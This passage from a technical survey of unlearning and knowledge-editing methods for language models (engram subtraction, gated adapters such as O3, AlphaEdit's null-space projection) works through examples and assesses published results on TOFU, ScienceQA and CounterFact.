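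Let the columns of $X^+$ be the inputs that reach a weight matrix $W$ while the model reads the forget set, and the columns of $X^-$ the inputs from reference texts that represent retained knowledge. The engram $W^+$ should do the same as $W$ on the forget set and nothing on the reference texts:

$$W^+X^+ = WX^+, \qquad W^+X^- = 0$$

Subtracting such a matrix from $W$ would silence the layer on the forget set and leave its outputs for the reference texts alone. With many more inputs than dimensions, no matrix normally meets both conditions exactly. The least-squares compromise is

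$$W^+ = W\Sigma^+(\Sigma^+ + \Sigma^-)^{\dagger}$$

where $\Sigma^+ = X^+X^{+\top}$ and $\Sigma^- = X^-X^{-\top}$ play the same part as $C$ did above. The dagger marks the pseudoinverse, which equals the ordinary inverse when there is one and gives the smallest solution when there isn't. The edited matrix is $W - \alpha W^+$, and the user chooses the strength $\alpha$.

Kwon and colleagues derive the formula with $W^+X^- = 0$ as a strict condition, but they acknowledge that it acts as a soft filter. Suppose the forget set and the reference texts both use a direction that doesn't mix with any other, with total squared strengths $a$ and $b$. The engram then contains the fraction $a/(a+b)$ of what $W$ does in that direction. If both use it equally, the subtraction removes only half of what should be removed for the forget set, and the formula doesn't guarantee that the reference texts stay unaffected,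 because they lose the same half.

In the worked example, let the forget set consist of the Space Needle's key $(1, 1)$, and let $\Sigma^-$ equal the earlier $C$. With $\alpha = 1$, the engram is

$$W^+ = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.11 & 0.44 \\ 0.11 & 0.44 \end{pmatrix}$$

The outputs of the layer after each kind of edit are as follows.

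| Key | Before | ROME | MEMIT, one layer | Engram subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Needle (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0.44) | (0.44, 0.44) |
| Common (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, −0.2) | (1, −0.11) | (0.89, −0.11) |
| Rare (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0.2) | (0, 0.56) | (−0.44, 0.56) |

ROME and MEMIT leave the first number unchanged because their target requires it. Subtracting the engram shrinks both numbers, so it weakens "is a tower" as well as "is in Seattle". The subtraction is the same change that MEMIT's formula gives when the new value is zero, so it needs no search for a value.

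Aiming for a zero value can remove more than the one fact. Kwon and colleagues derive this target by assuming that all the model's weights were zero before training, so everything $W$ does with the forget set counts as memory of it, including whatever the layer contributes to grammar or to other facts about the same subject. Only the reference texts protect those contributions, so their selection matters. For the Space Needle, they should include sentences about its height and its architect. The method also does not determine what the model will answer once the layers output zero for the forget set.

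In language models, the method collects inputs from all the text in the forget set, not only from the last token of a subject, and it edits attention matrices as well as feed-forward ones. It needs no target and no gradient steps. Because the $\Sigma$ matrices are sums, a user can compute and store one for each topic, then later subtract any combination of topics.

Kwon and colleagues tried this on Llama-3.2-1B with TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictional authors that the model is first trained to answer. With $\alpha = 0.6$ throughout, the exact memorisation score fell from 1 to 0.007, compared with 0.095 for the best of eight trained methods. But general utility dropped to 0.88, compared with 0.99 for a model not trained on the forget set. Scaling $\alpha$ separately for each matrix, according to the relative size of its engram, raised utility to 0.93, while memorisation stayed low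 at 0.028.

The method does worse on privacy, where a model trained without the forget set scores 1. The engram method with scaled strengths reached 0.65, against 0.95 for the preference-training method AltPO. This fits the design, since silencing a layer doesn't make a model behave as if it had never been trained on the material, and Kwon and colleagues don't claim it does. They recommend the method for cases with many topics to remove or little computing power. An edit took about two minutes, while the trained methods took tens of minutes. These figures describe a model right after the fact is removed, but Schessl (2026), in *Forgetting Is Not a Fix*, found that later subtractions can partly restore it.

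The engrams were largest, relative to the original weights, in the query and key matrices of attention, which determine how strongly each position draws on the others, and in the gate matrices of the feed-forward layers, which control what passes through those layers. Editing only these matrices gave the same overall score as editing all of them, and leaving them out made the removal fail. But ROME's edits also work, and they change only the output matrix of a feed-forward layer. Kwon and colleagues present the pattern as the location of the memory trace, but given the findings of Hase and colleagues, it is safer to treat these matrices as one more set of weights through which an edit can take effect.

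## Training a separate adapter and deciding when it applies

An operator who trains an adapter has to decide what it should learn and which prompts it should act on, but doesn't have to work out which layer holds the fact.

### Adding a new answer or subtracting the old one

Most adapters for removal teach the model a different answer. Training adjusts the adapter's two matrices, $A$ and $B$, to reduce

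$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(\hat{y}_i \mid x_i;\, W + AB)$$

where $x_i$ is a prompt from the forget set and $\hat{y}_i$ is its replacement answer. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning*, built a system called O3 around an adapter of this kind. For open questions they wrote a list of polite refusals, such as "I'm not certain about that", and assigned them to the prompts at random. For multiple-choice questions they replaced the correct option with one drawn at random from those available.

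A subtractive adapter starts from the opposite end. The operator trains it on the unwanted text itself, so that $W + AB$ states the forget set more readily than $W$ does, and then reverses the change:

$$W' = W - \lambda AB$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength. To see what this relies on, let $g(t)$ be the log-probability of "Seattle" when the matrix is $W + tAB$. Training makes $g(1)$ larger than $g(0)$. Subtraction uses the model at $t = -\lambda$ and assumes that the same line continues downwards on the other side of zero:

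$$g(-\lambda) \approx g(0) - \lambda g'(0)$$

The approximation is good for small $\lambda$ and can fail for larger ones, because training never visited that side.

This approach saves the operator from writing replacement answers and avoids a weakness of gradient ascent, which can push a probability down without limit. Ordinary training instead slows as the probability of the text approaches one, but this causes trouble when the model already knows the fact well. Each training step raises the score of the correct word in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the word's current probability. GPT-J gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 in the trace by Hase and colleagues, so the increase in score is only 0.077 of the maximum. The adapter may then learn much of the style and format of the training passages instead of the fact, and subtracting it damages the model's handling of that style everywhere.

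Researchers who use subtraction therefore try to limit which weights it changes. *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) looks for the weight updates that correspond to copyrighted text and removes them, and adds a training term based on random labels. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also restricts the change to parameters linked to the target knowledge, because it finds that the damage grows with successive unlearning requests.

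A subtractive adapter doesn't specify a new answer, and neither does the engram that Kwon and colleagues subtract. The adapter file is also sensitive, because adding $AB$ to the original model makes that model better at reciting the material that the subtraction is meant to remove. The operator should therefore delete the adapter after the subtraction.

### Attached, merged or gated

An attached adapter adds $ABh$ to the ordinary output $Wh$ for every input vector $h$. Merging it into $W$ gives the same answers apart from rounding.

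In both cases the adapter acts on every prompt. If it is trained only on refusals to questions about the Space Needle, nothing in its training prevents it from changing answers about the Eiffel Tower. To protect other facts, the operator can include them in the training or restrict the adapter's input directions, as projected adapters do. Ye and colleagues measured considerable losses in retained knowledge without enough protection.

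A gate makes the adapter's strength depend on the prompt $x$:

$$h' = Wh + w(x)\,ABh$$

When $w(x) = 1$, the adapter applies in full, and when $w(x) = 0$, the layer computes exactly what it did before. Because $W + w(x)AB$ changes from prompt to prompt, the operator can't merge the adapter and the original weights into a single matrix. The operator has to keep them separate and also needs a way to compute $w(x)$.

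### How O3 recognises a forget-set prompt

O3 adds one rank-8 adapter to Llama-2-7B and uses it for all unlearning requests. Gao and colleagues train this adapter further for each new request, with a penalty that discourages changes along directions already in use. A separate, much smaller model, RoBERTa-large, estimates how closely each prompt resembles the forget set. For every request, they also train a small adapter for this detector.

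The detector is trained only on the forget set. Gao and colleagues use 80% of the set for training and set the other 20% aside. They treat the task as out-of-distribution detection, which means learning what one collection of texts looks like and flagging whatever differs from it. The operator therefore needs no sample of retained knowledge, which is convenient because the original training data may be unavailable and it is hard to list everything a removal might damage.

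Training begins by hiding 15% of the tokens in each text. The detector turns the masked text into a vector $u_i$, and a slowly updated copy of the detector turns each intact text into a vector $v_j$. At every layer, the similarities become probabilities:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{\exp(u_i \cdot v_j)}{\sum_k \exp(u_i \cdot v_k)}$$

The loss is the entropy $-\sum_{i,j} q_{ij}\log q_{ij}$, which is smallest when each masked text matches exactly one intact text. The formula doesn't require that match to be the correct one, so the method relies on RoBERTa already placing a text near its masked copy. A second loss trains the detector to predict the masked words, to preserve its general language ability.

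Gao and colleagues then compute a score for each layer. Let $f_l(x)$ be the detector's average token vector at layer $l$, and let $\mu_l$ and $\Sigma_l$ be the mean and covariance of these vectors over the training part of the forget set. The score is

$$s_l(x) = (f_l(x)-\mu_l)^{\top}\Sigma_l^{-1}(f_l(x)-\mu_l) \;-\; 1000\,\max_i \cos\big(f_l(x), f_l(x_i)\big)$$

The part before the minus sign is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the prompt lies from the average and gives more weight to offsets in directions where the forget set varies little. An offset of 2 adds 1 where the variance is 4, and 16 where the variance is 0.25. The remaining part measures how similar the prompt is to its closest match in the forget set, and the factor of 1,000 brings the two parts to a comparable size.

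The nearest-prompt term matters most for small requests, where the covariance is estimated from few examples. The first request in the TOFU test has 40 questions, 32 of which are used for training. A covariance matrix estimated from 32 points in RoBERTa-large's 1,024 dimensions has no inverse, so an implementation needs a substitute such as the pseudoinverse, and the resulting distance is rough. It would be even rougher for someone who wants to remove one fact and supplies only a dozen paraphrases.

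The scores of all layers form a vector $s(x)$. A one-class support vector machine, a standard method for enclosing a cloud of points, fits a sphere around the vectors from the forget set, with centre $c$ and radius $R$. The signed distance to the boundary is

$$d(x) = \|s(x) - c\| - R$$

It is negative inside the sphere and positive outside.

### From distance to weight

A yes-or-no gate would switch the adapter on inside some range of $d(x)$ and off elsewhere. O3 uses a graded weight instead. Gao and colleagues fit one normal curve to the distances of the 80% used in training and another to those of the 20% set aside, and average the two curves. Let $F(d)$ be the fraction of the averaged curve that lies below $d$, and let $d_0$ be its midpoint, where $F(d_0) = 0.5$. With $p = F(d(x))$ and, for the mirror image of the same distance, $p' = F(2d_0 - d(x))$, the weight is

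$$w(x) = \sigma\big(10\,[1 - \max(p, p') + \min(p, p')]\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The bracket equals $1 - |p - p'|$. At the midpoint, $p$ and $p'$ are both 0.5, so the bracket is 1. Far from the midpoint on either side, one approaches 1 and the other 0, so the bracket approaches 0. The table gives the weight when the averaged curve is normal.

| Distance from the midpoint, in standard deviations | Bracket | $w(x)$ | $2w(x) - 1$ |
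|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.317 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.046 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.003 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| very far | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

The bracketed term is never negative, and $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, so by the printed formula the weight cannot fall below one half. Even an unrelated input, such as a bread recipe, would run with the adapter at half strength. When there are several requests, O3 takes the largest of their weights, so extra requests cannot lower the result. Gao and colleagues write that detaching the adapter makes more sense when the weight is low, but their published algorithm has no cut-off for detaching it.

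O3's reported results don't look like those of a model that applies half the adapter to every prompt. On two sets of questions about real authors and world facts, accuracy was 89.0% and 86.3% before any removal, and both figures were identical after each of the first two requests, with no variation across three runs. Either the released code departs from the printed formula, perhaps by rescaling the weight, or applying half the adapter doesn't change those answers. Anyone who reuses the method can check which is true by printing the weights for a few unrelated prompts. The formula alone doesn't support a claim that O3 leaves the base model unchanged on other inputs.

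Rescaling to $2w(x) - 1$, as in the last column, would lower the minimum weight to zero but weaken forgetting somewhat. For prompts that resemble the forget set, the bracketed term is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, again assuming a normal curve. About 22% of these prompts would get a weight below 0.9 before rescaling, and about 11% would get the adapter at less than half strength after rescaling.

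Suppose the model's score for "Seattle" starts 6 points above its score for a refusal, and the full adapter moves it to 6 points below, with the shift proportional to the adapter's weight. Considering only these two answers, the probability of "Seattle" is 0.998 with no adapter, 0.95 at a weight of 0.25, 0.5 at 0.5, 0.05 at 0.75 and 0.002 at full weight. Most of the change happens in a narrow range of weights around the point where the two scores cross, and a stronger adapter makes them cross at a lower weight.

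Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured such a curve for their own adapter in *Rotation Control Unlearning*. On ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, low weights had no effect. Forgetting began between 0.15 and 0.3 (they give both figures) and was essentially complete by 0.45 to 0.5. On TOFU, the change happened between about 0.2 and 0.6. If O3's adapter responded similarly, a minimum weight of 0.5 would make the model refuse or answer wrongly on nearly everything, which is another reason to suspect that the code and the formula differ.

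The adapter that Zhang and colleagues use has a different form, so the comparison is loose. It multiplies the original matrix:

$$W_x = (I + \beta AB)W$$

A penalty pushes $AB$ towards being antisymmetric (its transpose equals its negative). A small change of that kind acts like a rotation. In two dimensions, the matrix with rows $(1, -\theta)$ and $(\theta, 1)$ turns a vector by almost exactly the angle $\theta$ when $\theta$ is small, so multiplying $AB$ by $\beta$ multiplies the angle by $\beta$. They present this angle as a measure of how far the model has forgotten. The angle measures the size of the weight change, but in their sweep forgetting starts late and is complete before the angle reaches its maximum.

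The gate sets $\beta$ to exactly 0 when similarity is below a threshold. At the threshold, $\beta$ jumps to 0.35, and from there it rises to 0.45 on ScienceQA and 0.6 on TOFU. Accuracy on real authors and world facts stayed exactly at the base model's level through all three TOFU requests. Accuracy on the retained fictional authors, who most resemble the forgotten ones, fell from 85.8% to 85.6%, presumably because the gate opened for a few questions about them.

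### What O3 forgets, what it keeps and what it costs

TOFU's three forget sets cover 1%, 5% and 10% of its fictional authors, and Gao and colleagues removed them one after another. The table shows percentage accuracy after the last removal. "Held-out" questions come from the same distribution as the forget set but were not used in training.

| Method | Forgotten questions | Held-out questions | Other fictional authors | Real authors |
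|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 85.3 | 90.0 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
| O3 | 15.5 | 19.7 | 84.9 | 88.8 |
| Refusal training, whole model | 38.2 | 47.1 | 81.4 | 86.3 |
| The same with a second-order optimiser | 34.5 | 40.0 | 80.2 | 86.7 |
| NPO | 77.6 | 79.2 | 81.4 | 87.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 17.1 | 14.2 | 19.0 | 0 |

Gradient ascent matches O3 on forgetting but ruins the model. O3 achieves 69.8 points of forgetting and loses 0.9 points on the other fictional authors. It uses no retained data, while Gao and colleagues gave the competing methods plenty of it. The refusal-trained models learned the same sort of answer as O3 but had no gate, so the gate is a likely reason for O3's advantage. However, refusal training also changed all of the models' weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the gate's effect.

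A program converts the model's response into a vector and counts the response as correct if the vector is closer to the true answer than to any of several wrong ones. A refusal isn't close to any of these answers, but some refusals will be nearest to the true one by chance and be counted as correct. The model therefore did not necessarily state the fact in the remaining 15.5% of cases.

Results from Zhang and colleagues make the size of the effect less certain. They list O3 at 30.9% on the forgotten questions and 25.0% on the held-out ones, although their figures for the competing methods match those of Gao and colleagues. Their own method reached 20.6% and 17.5%, which beats their figures for O3 but falls short of O3's original figure on the forgotten questions.

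When each request contained only ten prompts, which is closer to removing a single fact, the model with O3 answered 23.7% of the forgotten questions and 26.6% of the held-out questions correctly, and its accuracy on the other fictional authors was 85.0%. The small forget set therefore made removal less effective without visibly harming what the model should keep. However, a ten-prompt TOFU request covers at least one whole author, and prompts about an invented novelist are easier to tell from ordinary questions than prompts about one property of a famous tower.

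O3 did worse on CLINC150, where the model has to identify what a user wants, such as transferring money. After Gao and colleagues removed the domains of work, travel and home, the model still classified 40.6% of the forgotten requests and 42.4% of the held-out ones correctly, compared with 99.9% before. Accuracy was 10.3% after the first removal and 50.5% after the second. The refusal-trained models did even worse, at 56.2% and 58.8%, and the methods that reached zero did so partly by producing empty or repetitive text.

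ScienceQA gave the lowest figures. After the removal of biology, physics, chemistry and economics, O3 answered 9.3% of the forgotten questions and 14.0% of the held-out ones correctly. Accuracy near chance would have been a better sign of forgetting than accuracy near zero, and chance is at least 20% here because the questions have two to five options. A model that scores well below chance on questions it never trained on must be using some knowledge of the right option to avoid it, unless many of its outputs name no option at all. When there are only two options, anyone who notices this pattern can find the right answer by choosing the option the model didn't.

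Gao and colleagues also compared the graded weight with a hard gate, which loads the full adapter whenever $d(x)$ falls within the range found in the forget set and detaches it otherwise. On ScienceQA, the model still answered 38.0% of the forgotten questions correctly with the hard gate, against 9.3% with the graded weight, which they take as support for grading. The gap is puzzling because the range contains every forget-set prompt by construction, so the hard gate should have fully applied the adapter to all of them. Raising the factor in the weight formula above 10 improved forgetting but harmed retained knowledge. This is expected because a larger factor pushes every weight above one half closer to one.

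Differences of a few points aren't very reliable, since the rank-8 adapter scored 16.3% on the forgotten questions instead of 9.3% in a separate series on the same four ScienceQA removals. In that series, rank 32 did better (5.8%) and rank 128 did far worse (46.7%), so a larger adapter doesn't necessarily forget more.

O3 adds a modest amount of computation and storage. The plain model takes 13,215 million operations on the test input, and O3 takes 13,964 million, about 5.6% more, nearly all of it from the detector. The model occupies 12,862 megabytes, the detector 1,450 and the adapter 39, so O3 needs 11.6% more storage. Gao and colleagues expect that using Llama's own hidden states for detection would eliminate most of this overhead. In the present design, however, every prompt must pass through the detector once for each past request, so the computation grows with the number of removals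 unless requests share a detector.

### What a gate can guarantee

If $w(x) = 0$ for a prompt, every layer computes $Wh$ as before, so the output is exactly that of the original model, however badly the adapter was trained. No method that changes the weights for all inputs can guarantee this. The guarantee doesn't require a list of facts to retain, but it protects unrelated prompts only if the detector gives them a weight of exactly zero.

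If the detector misses a question about the Space Needle's location and gives it a weight of zero, the unaltered model answers "Seattle". If it raises a false alarm and gives a high weight to a question outside the forget set, the user gets a refusal or a wrong answer. Because forget-set prompts are rare in normal use, false alarms can outnumber misses even when the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose that 100 of a million prompts ask where the Space Needle is, and that the detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It then misses five of the Space Needle questions and wrongly flags 9,999 other prompts.

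Gao and colleagues report the detector's AUROC, the chance that the detector ranks a random forget-set prompt above a random retained one. The AUROC between forgotten and retained TOFU authors was 97.8% for the first request and 93.0% for the third, so the detector put about 7% of such pairs in the wrong order on the third request. AUROC doesn't measure how many errors occur at a particular setting of the gate. An operator has to count misses and false alarms on real traffic to find that number.

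Detection is hardest when the aim is to remove a single fact, such as the location of the Space Needle. "How tall is the Space Needle?" shares its subject and most of its wording with "Where is the Space Needle?", and a detector trained only on the forget set has no examples showing that questions about height are allowed. If the detector activates an adapter trained only on refusals, the model will probably refuse to give the height too. Training the detector on neighbouring facts as well would help, but the method would then need retained data.

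A request for a list of famous towers with their cities may look very little like the forget set, yet its answer contains the fact, and O3 scores only the prompt. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that RoBERTa handles long and complex inputs poorly, and that it cannot handle requests that depend on the context of a conversation, such as forgetting a topic from someone's chat history. They also tested the detector on inputs with characters altered to mislead it. AUROC for the third request fell only from 93.0% to 92.2%, and accuracy on the forgotten questions rose from 15.5% to 17.4%. These results are encouraging for one type of alteration, but they are little evidence of how the detector would handle paraphrases or indirect questions.

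Once a detector has recognised a forbidden question, a few lines of code could return a stock refusal without calling the language model, which raises the question of whether the adapter is needed. Gao and colleagues argue from O3's design and results that it is more than external blocking. The adapter does allow graded behaviour and answers that fit the question. But none of the seven methods in their main comparison is a plain filter, so the experiments don't show how much the adapter adds to the detector.

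### Detaching the adapter

O3 keeps the original matrices, the adapter and the detector separate, so anyone who has its files can run the model without the adapter. This requires no attack or expertise, and it fully restores the old answers because training never changed $W$. Since a gated adapter can't be merged into $W$, an operator who publishes one must also publish the original model.

Merging offers somewhat more protection, because a recipient of $W + AB$ who has neither $W$ nor the adapter cannot undo the change by subtraction. But for a public model such as Llama-2, anyone can download $W$ and subtract it from the merged weights to recover the adapter. Merging therefore helps mainly when the model learned the knowledge in private training and nobody has released the earlier version.

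Gao and colleagues tested whether further training restores the removed knowledge. After training on related science questions, accuracy on held-out ScienceQA questions rose by 3.7 points for O3, to 17.7%, and by 24.0 and 30.3 points for the two refusal-trained models. This suggests that O3's unlearning would hold up better than refusal training when an operator later trains the model for ordinary purposes. O3 offers no security against someone who has the model files, because they can recover the knowledge without retraining.

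Gao and colleagues argue that removing knowledge from the weights is often unnecessary. Most people use the strongest models through a company's servers and never have the model files. These users can't tell which version of the model the company runs, even after a weight edit. Gao and colleagues propose cryptographic proofs, such as zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a user verify that an answer came from the approved system without seeing its weights. Such a proof would verify only that the knowledge is suppressed, since the approved system still contains the original matrices. That may be enough for a company that wants to keep an answer out of its product.

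O3 is a poor fit for a request to delete personal data because it leaves the model's original weights unchanged and has to store vectors of the prompts it is meant to forget. For as long as the gate is in use, the nearest-prompt term compares each new input with these vectors at every layer. The vectors are not readable text, but a person who asked a company to delete a biography might reasonably object that the company now holds a component trained to recognise it.

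## Protecting retained knowledge by projection

Projection restricts the weight change so that it has no effect on a chosen set of input vectors. It therefore needs no detector, unlike O3's gate, which protects a prompt only if the detector gives that prompt a weight of zero. The same algebra applies to weight edits and adapters, and an operator can merge a projected adapter into the model.

### From one layer to the whole network

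Let the columns of $K_0$ be the keys of the knowledge to keep. Their span is the set of all their combinations. Let the columns of $Q$ be perpendicular vectors of length one with the same span, and let $P = I - QQ^{\top}$. Every column of $K_0$ has the form $Qc$ for some list of coefficients $c$, and $Q^{\top}Q = I$, so

$$PQc = Qc - Q(Q^{\top}Q)c = 0$$

It follows that $PK_0 = 0$, and for any change $\Delta$

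$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0 + \Delta PK_0 = WK_0$$

The proof doesn't depend on where $\Delta$ comes from. For an adapter, the restricted change is $ABP$, so $P$ projects each vector before it enters the adapter.

Edits and adapters usually change several layers, each with its own $K_0$ and $P$. If a prompt's vectors in the original model lie in the protected span at every modified layer and every token position, the changed model produces the same final word probabilities as the original. The two models compute the same numbers up to the first modified matrix, so that matrix receives its original, protected inputs and returns its original outputs. The next modified matrix therefore also receives its original inputs, and the same reasoning applies to each later one.

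The condition on token positions is hard to meet because a modified matrix acts on every token. Protecting only the vector at the end of "Eiffel Tower" isn't enough. If the vector for another token in the prompt lies outside the span, the output there can change, and attention can carry that change to later positions. Each token the model generates adds another position that has to meet the condition.

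For an input $k$ outside the sample, the layer's output shifts by $\Delta Pk$, and

$$\|\Delta Pk\| \leq \|\Delta\|\,\|Pk\|$$

where $\|\Delta\|$ is the largest factor by which $\Delta$ stretches any vector. If only 1% of a key's length lies outside the protected span, the shift is at most 1% of what $\Delta$ could do to a key of that length. This bound holds for one layer. Once its output has shifted, later layers receive inputs that the original model never produced, and these may lie further outside their protected spans. The bound therefore doesn't limit how much the final answer can change, unless one also knows how strongly the later layers amplify a shift.

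### What the protection costs

Suppose the removal has to shift the value of the target key $k_*$ by $r$. The smallest restricted change that does this is

$$\Delta P = \frac{r\,(Pk_*)^{\top}}{\|Pk_*\|^2}$$

The projected change has size $\|r\|/\|Pk_*\|$, compared with $\|r\|/\|k_*\|$ for an unrestricted change. If only a tenth of the key's length lies outside the protected span, the projected change is ten times larger, as in the introductory example. The extra size affects only unprotected inputs. The change shifts the output for another input $x$ by $r$ multiplied by $(Pk_*)\cdot x/\|Pk_*\|^2$. If $x$ and $k_*$ both have length one and $x$ points along $Pk_*$, the output for $x$ shifts ten times as far as the target's output.

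In the running example, the Space Needle has the key $(1, 1)$, and the edit should shift its value by $r = (0, -1)$. Protecting the common key $(1, 0)$ leaves $Pk_* = (0, 1)$, so the change is

$$\Delta P = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The table compares it with ROME, whose covariance term only makes damage to common keys more expensive.

| Key | Before | ROME | Projected edit |
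|---|---|---|---|
| Space Needle (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Common (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, −0.2) | (1, 0) |
| Rare (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0.2) | (0, 0) |
| Close neighbour (1, 0.9) | (1, 0.9) | (1, −0.02) | (1, 0) |

The common key no longer shifts, while the rare key shifts by 1 instead of 0.8. The shift for the close neighbour, which could be another Seattle landmark, only falls from 0.92 to 0.9.

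One could protect the neighbour's key instead of the common one. The free direction is then proportional to $(-0.9, 1)$, and very little of the Space Needle's key lies along it. The required change is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 9 & -10 \end{pmatrix}$$

This leaves $(1, 0.9)$ unchanged and moves the Space Needle to $(1, 0)$, but it shifts the common key by 9 and the rare key by 10.

With $(1, 0)$ protected, an edit can't change the output for a target key equal to $(1, 0)$. This conflict can easily happen in practice. In ROME, all facts about a subject share a key, so a retained sentence about the Space Needle's height can put the Space Needle's key into $K_0$ and block the removal of the fact about its city. The retained sample therefore has to leave out the target subject, and the choice of the new value has to protect the subject's other properties.

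### How AlphaEdit estimates the protected span

Like ROME, the best-known editing method based on projection, which Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, introduced, relies on a sample of Wikipedia. It estimates $K_0$ from 100,000 facts drawn at random. The method works with the square matrix $K_0K_0^{\top}$, which is much smaller than $K_0$. The two have the same null space because

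$$x^{\top}K_0K_0^{\top}x = \|K_0^{\top}x\|^2$$

and the right-hand side is zero only if $x$ is perpendicular to every sampled key.

AlphaEdit then splits the space into perpendicular directions (eigenvectors). Each direction's eigenvalue is the total squared strength of the sampled keys along it. With so many samples, hardly any eigenvalue is exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues treat every direction with an eigenvalue of at most 0.01 as free and protect the rest. The projection matrix is $P = \hat{U}\hat{U}^{\top}$, where the columns of $\hat{U}$ are the free directions. A user computes $P$ once per model and layer and reuses it for all later edits.

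The cut-off makes the guarantee approximate even for the sample. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, state the resulting bound for a general cut-off $\gamma$:

$$\|\Delta PK_0\|_F \leq \sqrt{\gamma}\,\|\Delta P\|_F$$

The norm with subscript $F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. With $\gamma = 0.01$, the combined shift over all sampled keys is at most a tenth of the size of the change. If a program averages over the sample instead of summing, the bound applies only to the root-mean-square shift per key, which is a much weaker guarantee. In either case, the bound is looser when the change is large, as it can be for a target that lies mostly within the span.

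The weight change itself resembles MEMIT's:

$$\Delta_{\text{AlphaEdit}} = RK_1^{\top}P\,(K_pK_p^{\top}P + K_1K_1^{\top}P + I)^{-1}$$

As before, $K_1$ holds the keys to edit and $R$ the gaps between their new and current values. $K_p$ holds the keys of earlier edits, which the formula discourages the new change from disturbing. The identity matrix comes from a penalty on large changes. For a single fact with no earlier edits, the formula reduces to

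$$\frac{r\,(Pk_*)^{\top}}{1 + \|Pk_*\|^2}$$

and closes only the fraction $\|Pk_*\|^2/(1 + \|Pk_*\|^2)$ of the gap. In the running example, with $(1, 0)$ protected, that is one half, so the Space Needle ends at $(1, 0.5)$. If the free part of the key had length 0.1, the formula would close about 1% of the gap. The penalty thus prevents the tenfold change described above, but the fact stays almost intact. Keys in real models can be much longer than in this example, in which case the penalty matters less.

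Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. The table reports the same percentage measures as the CounterFact table for ROME and MEMIT.

| Model | Direct prompt, MEMIT | Direct prompt, AlphaEdit | Neighbours, unedited | Neighbours, MEMIT | Neighbours, AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 65.7 | 98.9 | 89.5 | 51.6 | 67.9 |
| GPT-J | 98.6 | 99.8 | 83.1 | 63.6 | 75.5 |
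| GPT-2 XL | 94.7 | 99.5 | 78.5 | 60.5 | 66.4 |

AlphaEdit beats MEMIT in every column, but on Llama-3-8B it still lowers the score on neighbouring facts by 21.6 points. The algebra guarantees protection only for the sampled keys and their combinations, and the neighbours' keys evidently lie partly outside these. The claim that the projection leaves preserved knowledge undisturbed therefore doesn't extend to every unedited fact. On six general language tests, such as judging sentiment and grammar, Llama-3-8B kept its original scores after 3,000 edits with AlphaEdit, whereas the scores of models edited with the older methods had dropped towards zero by 2,000.

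### Independent tests of AlphaEdit

Suresh and Hariharan (2026) repeated these experiments with the published code in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*. Their scores after 2,000 edits agree closely with the originals. For Llama-3-8B, they obtained 99.3% on the direct prompt and 69.0% on neighbours, but the edited models produced incoherent text. They found a fault in the program that generates the text, but the edited models' output was still incoherent after they replaced it. It remains unclear whether the rest of the code or the edits themselves caused the problem. Someone who removes a fact from a deployed model should therefore read some of its output, because this kind of damage may not show up in scores that only compare two answers.

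Among newer models, Qwen2.5-3B did best. Its direct-prompt score rose to 99.8%, while its score on neighbours fell only from 84.0% to 80.0%. The edits also took effect in two small Llama 3.2 models, but their scores on neighbours fell by 21 and 25 points. The edits failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2. Before editing, Phi-3 already scored 46% on the direct prompt, compared with 8% to 22% for the models on which the method worked. The Phi-3 result may therefore reflect a fault in the evaluation.

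Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the problem with Gemma-2 is a normalisation step after the feed-forward layer. This step rescales the layer's output, which they suggest invalidates the mathematical assumptions of the projection. The normalisation could well explain why the edits failed to produce the new answer, but the preservation proof above doesn't depend on what comes after the matrix. If $W$ returns the same output for a protected key, any later normalisation gives the same result too. Gemma-2's score on unrelated zsRE questions still fell from 12.4% to 0.5%, so the cause of that drop must be inputs outside the protected span or an error in the implementation.

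Suresh and Hariharan also extended the test to 10,000 edits. At 5,000, all four models scored between 48% and 50% on the direct prompt, about what guessing between the two answers would give. At 10,000, GPT-J had recovered to 97.8% and Llama-3-8B to 69.4%, while the other two had not recovered. They leave open whether GPT-J's recovery is real or an artefact of the evaluation. Llama-3-8B also lost general ability. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1, and its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1.

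The exact guarantee holds for any number of edits if every change has the form $\Delta_i P$ with the same $P$, because the sum of the changes also gives zero on $K_0$. The decline must therefore come from unprotected inputs, the small residuals that the cut-off allows, or faulty code. Suresh and Hariharan propose that the free directions fill up, but they didn't test this. They scored the models' answers and did not measure the layer outputs for the sampled keys, so their results show how much the guarantee protects in practice, but not whether it holds for those keys.

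### Protecting harmless material from the same field

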